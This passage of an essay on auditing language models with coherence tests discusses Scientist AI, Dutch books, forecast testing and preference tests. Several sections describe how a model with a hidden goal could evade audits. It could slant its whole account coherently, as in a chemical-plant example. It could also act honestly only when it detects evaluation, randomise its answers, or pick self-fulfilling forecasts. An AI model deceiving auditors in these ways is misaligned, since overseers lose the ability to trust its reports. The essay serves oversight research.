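Every sentence in a market has one price on each day, and looking at the price doesn't change it. A language model doesn't keep a list of probabilities, so an auditor has to get each one by asking a question, and the answer depends on how they ask it. In earlier experiments, a probability could change because of a note about a phone's battery or a change of format.

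The role a prompt assigns also matters. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Wen told models to act as specialists, such as biotechnology experts or economists. In these roles, their choices of what to buy were considerably less consistent with any fixed set of preferences. The study tested preferences, not probabilities, but an auditor who asks for probabilities also has to decide whether to assign a role and which one.

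The auditor also has to decide in advance how long the model may reason, because its first guess and its answer after ten minutes could each count as the price. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models broke the standard axioms of rational choice much less often when they used more reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in which a model works towards its answer).

Even when all of this stays the same, random sampling can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers a question with 55% or 65%, with equal probability, and independently answers its negation with 35% or 45%, also with equal probability. The averages, 60% and 40%, are coherent. But an auditor who asks each question once has a 50% chance of getting answers that add up to 90% or 110%. In that case, the auditor can make a Dutch book that guarantees 5 cents for a total stake of one ticket. If the auditor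 asks each question 100 times and averages the answers, the typical error in each average falls from 5 percentage points to half a point, and the guaranteed profit almost disappears.

The right figure depends on the purpose of the audit. The average describes the model's general tendency, but a doctor who asks once gets a single answer. An auditor concerned about that doctor should score single answers, including their random variation.

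Averaging preserves coherence. If each set of answers comes from a probability distribution, their average comes from the average of those distributions. But averaging two logical inductors can produce a market that fails the logical induction criterion. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* proves this with two markets. The first prices each of its own χ<sub>n</sub> sentences close to 50 cents. The second uses stronger traders and prices the true sentences among them close to $1 and the false ones close to $0. The average prices are therefore close to 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader can buy whenever the price is near 75 cents, sell whenever it is near 25, and gain about 25 cents each time, so the averaged market fails the criterion.

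The linear program can treat different wordings of a question as separate statements, and it can handle most other variation in a model's answers the same way. With five wordings, four roles and three positions in a conversation, each question has 60 versions, so ten questions need 600 queries. The auditor then links the versions that should agree, such as those that differ only by an irrelevant note.

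It is harder to say whether answers from different roles should agree. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance when it acts as a weather forecaster and 75% when it plays a worried farmer in a story. A bettor can profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one, but this is evidence of incoherence only if both answers express one reasoner's beliefs. Andrews avoids the problem by testing one role at a time, which gives the auditor a well-defined set of prices for each role. But no pattern of bets can establish which set, if either, reflects what the network itself believes.

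## What passing would show about truth and hidden goals

A model's answers can pass every coherence test even if they are far from the truth or were shaped by something other than the evidence. Safety researchers worry especially about hidden goals, which would lead a system to choose answers for their effects on the world. Lies are hard to keep consistent, so coherence tests might seem a good way to expose such a goal.

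### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research or to vet other AI systems' actions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is the network without goals that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026.

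The design tries to block two routes by which a system might acquire goals. First, language models learn to imitate human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals. The Predictor's training data therefore record most text only as something somebody said, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Second, chatbots earn rewards for answers that people like, so their training selects answers for their effects. The Predictor's training would score only how closely its probabilities match those that follow from a fixed set of data and some starting assumptions, so what happens after someone reads an answer would never affect the score.

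LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* grants that an accurate predictor could still have hidden goals. It gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game.

A trusted forecaster can influence events through its forecasts alone. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever a well-known model gives their bank a high probability of failing. A forecast of 90% might start a run that gives the bank a 90% chance of failing, while a forecast of 5% would leave it with a 5% chance. Both forecasts are accurate, and either could belong to a coherent set of answers. A model that chose between them to serve a goal would pass both coherence and calibration tests.

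For this reason, Bengio and colleagues wanted every question to have exactly one correct answer. They suggested asking about an imagined world in which the model's output has no influence. They also suggested avoiding questions that assume something impossible, because the rules of probability allow any answer to them. In the 2026 design, a separate program chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit.

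### What its authors say about detection

Bengio and colleagues consider that part of the network might pursue a goal, give generally coherent explanations, and steer only the answers that matter for safety. Their design includes an Explainer, which writes intermediate statements, and a Predictor, which assigns them probabilities. If those statements don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will conflict, and training penalises such conflicts. They expect that a system steering towards harm would also have trouble keeping its answers consistent across paraphrases, implications and contradictions. They acknowledge that the Explainer would miss any beliefs the network holds but never puts into words.

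Bengio and colleagues also argue that dangerous predictors are rare. Suppose the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make all 10,000. They offer this number only to illustrate the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors could be correlated, because a single slanted belief, such as that the users are less vulnerable than they are, could produce all 10,000.

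The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training scores. The second is the most that training can multiply this share. Nobody can compute either quantity directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none can't confirm it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

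The 2025 paper adds that including a hidden agenda makes a theory of the world longer. Under the proposed starting assumptions, ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. This is a reason to expect few elaborate agendas, but a simple slant, such as "industrial accidents are rarer than the records suggest", adds little length to any theory.

### From a hidden goal to mismatched answers

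The argument that coherence tests would reveal a hidden goal has three premises: the goal changes some answers during the audit, the changed answers no longer fit the others, and such a mismatch is evidence of a hidden goal.

A model's goal might not affect its answers during an audit. Honest answers may already serve the goal, or the goal may concern situations the auditor never asks about. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Such a model could answer honestly during the audit and slant its answers afterwards.

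When a hidden goal changes some of a model's answers, whether they still fit its other answers depends on how the goal changes them. Suppose a model has a hidden goal of getting a chemical plant approved. The evidence supports a 10% chance that the plant will have a leak within ten years, and shows that half of all leaks are fatal.

| Statement | Honest answers | One answer changed | Whole account slanted |
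|---|---|---|---|
| The plant will leak | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| The plant will have a fatal leak | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The plant will not leak | 90% | 90% | 99% |

Changing only one answer is a lie that any good coherence test will catch, because the probabilities of a leak and of no leak then add up to 91% instead of 100%. The answers in the last column, however, are coherent.

The model produces the last column by dividing the odds of a leak by 11 and working out everything else from there. An honest model would do the same calculation after reading a report that was 11 times as likely to appear if the plant was never going to leak as if it was. The slanted model therefore gives the same answers as an honest model misled by one false report, and no test of coherence can tell them apart. As Andrews puts it, coherence leaves open which beliefs a model has. The slant also takes little more computation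 than honesty, because the model needs only one extra assumption.

Outcomes can expose the slant. If the model prices a leak at 1% and a bettor knows that the true chance for such plants is 10%, the bettor could turn $1 into $20 after about 21 independent cases. But each case takes ten years to resolve, and some important questions never resolve. Training would also push the Predictor away from a slant that conflicted with its data, so slanted answers could persist most easily where evidence is scarce.

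The third premise fails because honest systems are often incoherent too. None of the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested was coherent, and random sampling and limited computation can produce incoherence without any goal.

### How far a pass shifts the odds

Suppose systems with a hidden goal pass an audit 90% of the time, and other systems pass 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a system has no hidden goal by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the auditor initially saw a 10% chance of a hidden goal, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%.

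A failure is more informative than a pass. It doubles the odds of a hidden goal, since 10% of systems with one fail, compared with 5% of those without. The auditor's estimate of the probability of a hidden goal rises to 18%, so the system still probably doesn't have one.

| Pass rate with a hidden goal | Pass rate without one | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
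| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9.1% | 92% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 95% | 2.3% | 64% |

The second row describes an audit that almost never fails an honest system, perhaps because the auditor averages many answers to remove noise. A failure is now strong evidence of hidden goals, but a pass is hardly better evidence of honesty than before. As long as 90% of systems with hidden goals pass, a pass cannot multiply the odds that a system is honest by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. To make a pass reassuring, an auditor has to find tests that systems with hidden goals fail.

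Repeating the audit may not help. If the results were independent, 56 passes in a row would multiply the odds by 20. But a system that slants its whole account consistently will pass every time, and the 90% may consist mostly of such systems.

These pass rates are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers could train models to have known hidden goals, then audit them alongside ordinary versions of the same models. The estimates would apply only to goals like the planted ones.

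### Making the test more telling

An auditor can compare how coherent the model's answers are on questions that a suspected goal would affect and on similar questions that it wouldn't. For instance, the auditor could ask linked questions about the safety record of the model's developer, and the same questions about other companies. General noise should affect both sets equally. If the answers about the developer were much less coherent, that would need explaining, though the reason might only be that the model had less training data about that company.

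An auditor can also change how an answer will be used without changing the evidence. Bengio and colleagues require that information about the use of a prediction should affect the Predictor's probabilities only for later events. The auditor could ask whether a faulty valve caused an accident last year, and state in one version that a regulator will act on the answer and in another that nobody will read it. The two probabilities should match. To stop the model from treating the regulator's interest as evidence about the accident, the auditor can add that a coin toss decided whether the regulator would see the answer. The auditor also needs versions with irrelevant notes, because those alone can change a model's answers.

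This test can catch a model that slants its answers only when they will have an effect. It misses a model that slants its answers in every version, or one that doesn't believe what the auditor tells it.

Bengio and colleagues define a stricter property, consequence-invariance. Roughly, swapping future outcomes that the starting assumptions treat alike should leave the predictions unchanged. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor whose forecasts always pull the number towards 5 violates the property, because it treats that future differently from its equivalent mirror image, a pull towards −5. A pull towards 0 doesn't violate the property because it is its own mirror image. They say the property isn't a practical test for an auditor who can see only answers, because finding a violation requires a symmetry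 that preserves the logic of the whole world.

### Forecasters who know nothing

An account can be coherent but false, and testing it against outcomes does not fully solve this problem. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considered a forecaster who announces a probability each day before seeing the outcome. After a fixed number of days, the forecaster passes or fails a test based on all the forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the test rarely fails anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever those are. Sandroni proved that someone who knows nothing about the process can then pass just as reliably, on every possible sequence of outcomes, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

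The proof treats the test as a game in which an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecaster fail. If the opponent first had to reveal the probabilities it uses to pick them, the forecaster could announce those probabilities and pass, say, 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can randomise loses nothing by committing to a strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that passes at least 95% of the time against any opponent.

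A forecaster can pass a test without being well informed. Suppose a one-day test fails anyone who gives rain less than a 5% chance before a wet day, or more than a 95% chance before a dry one. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can always pass by answering 50%. The test can't reject that answer, because 50% might be the true probability.

Picking a test at random from a list doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster knows the list, because the same argument then applies to the average chance of passing. But the result depends on conditions an auditor can change.

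- The auditor can assume more about how outcomes arise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories (2013)* concerns processes in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, and for these a test exists that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably fool. *Testable forecasting (2021)* asks which other classes of process allow such tests.
- The auditor can demand a complete theory in advance. In *A nonmanipulable test (2009)*, the expert must state, before any data arrive, what the forecast would be after every possible history. A frozen model comes close to providing such a theory, since an auditor can ask it for a forecast after any invented history. However, an ignorant expert can still beat any test of this kind that has to give its verdict by a fixed date.

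Passing a test is more informative when the questions are drawn at random from a fixed pool, as in the tests of outcome indistinguishability. Suppose the model must answer every question before it sees any outcomes, and the test compares its average answer with the share of questions that resolve "yes". To pass, its average must be near 100% if every question in the pool resolves "yes", and near 0% if every question resolves "no". No set of answers fits both pools, so a model that can't tell which one it faces will fail on at least one of them at least half the time, even if it randomises. Sandroni's forecaster avoids this problem because it sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

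### Tests that require hard computation

Sandroni's theorem shows that a winning strategy exists but not that anyone can compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) constructed a linear-time test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving PSPACE-hard problems. These are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time method can solve them. If so, no efficient forecaster can fool the test without knowing something about the future. To fool it, an ignorant forecaster must act as the "prover" in an interactive proof, a procedure in which a weak computer questions a powerful one to check a claim that it couldn't check alone.

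Factoring gives a simpler test of the same kind. Suppose the early outcomes give a large number in binary, and the later ones give its two prime factors, smaller one first. A forecaster fails only if the correct factors appear and it had given those digits a combined probability below 1%. Someone who knows the true probabilities fails less than 1% of the time, because outcomes that unlikely rarely happen. To pass reliably, a forecaster who doesn't know them must give the factors at least a 1% chance after seeing only the large number. Anyone could then find the factors by drawing a few hundred guesses from those forecasts and multiplying each pair to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

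An auditor should include questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to work out without knowledge. A model that passes must have either the knowledge or an enormous amount of computation. But the result covers only those questions, so a model could do well on them and know nothing about medicine. Fortnow and Vohra's test also does not distinguish honest models from deceitful ones, because a well-informed model that answers these questions truthfully will pass whatever its goals are.

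### Coherent preferences

A system that pursues a goal has preferences among outcomes as well as beliefs, so testing a model's choices might reveal more than testing its beliefs. Andrews proposes two tests of choices, both complete in the same sense as the linear program.

The first uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. An auditor gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, and repeats this with other prices. Suppose the model has $10 each week:

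| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

In week 1, the model could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer the week 1 basket in week 1 and the week 2 basket in week 2. No fixed preference in which more is better can explain both choices. Afriat proved that if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, even across longer chains of choices, some utility function (a score for each basket) explains them all. A common measure of the violation is the fraction to which the auditor would have to shrink the budgets in these comparisons to remove the contradiction, which here is 0.8. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, higher than human subjects,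 though the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

Andrews's other test comes from work by Echenique and Saito (2015) and covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides its money among tickets that pay out in different circumstances. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents, and the model buys more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets. If it prefers more money and doesn't seek risk, it must give rain at least a 60% chance. If the prices are then reversed and the model buys more dry-weather tickets than rain tickets, it must give dry weather at least a 60% chance, so no single set of beliefs is consistent with both purchases.

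This test could reveal a model that states one set of probabilities and acts on another, which a test of stated probabilities alone can't do. Andrews found no published use of the test on language models. He cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models stated did not fully explain their decisions. That mismatch, like incoherent beliefs, can have innocent causes.

### Whether coherent preferences are a warning

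Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice, and that their value systems became more coherent with scale. Some of the goals that emerged were unappealing. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) then found in stress tests that much incoherence remained, so the strength of the earlier finding is disputed.

On one view, an auditor who hopes to find no goals should worry more when a system passes a preference test than when it fails. A system can't pursue a goal effectively if its choices keep undoing one another, and a system whose choices fit one utility function across many situations behaves as if it had a goal.

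The opposing view is that passing is too easy to be worrying. A one-line program that always spends half its budget on apples and half on bread passes every test based on Afriat's theorem, because its choices maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves, yet nobody would say it has a hidden agenda. Andrews notes that some researchers doubt whether theories of rational choice are a good basis for judging language models.

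Coherent preferences may make a bad goal easier to find. If a model's choices fit a utility function, an auditor can estimate the function and check it for anything objectionable. If the choices contradict one another, the auditor has no single objective to examine, but the model may still have a goal that affects only a few rare decisions. A model could also hide a goal by answering the auditor's questions about what to buy at random.

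A pass therefore isn't evidence for or against hidden goals until the auditor knows whose preferences the test measured. The Predictor is supposed to have no preferences of its own. If an auditor asked it what a particular shopper would buy, it would predict that shopper's choices, and whether they were coherent would depend on the shopper. The same may be true of a chatbot playing a role. A preference would be stronger evidence of a goal if it stayed the same in every role the auditor assigned and also shifted the model's probabilities when nobody had asked the model to choose anything.
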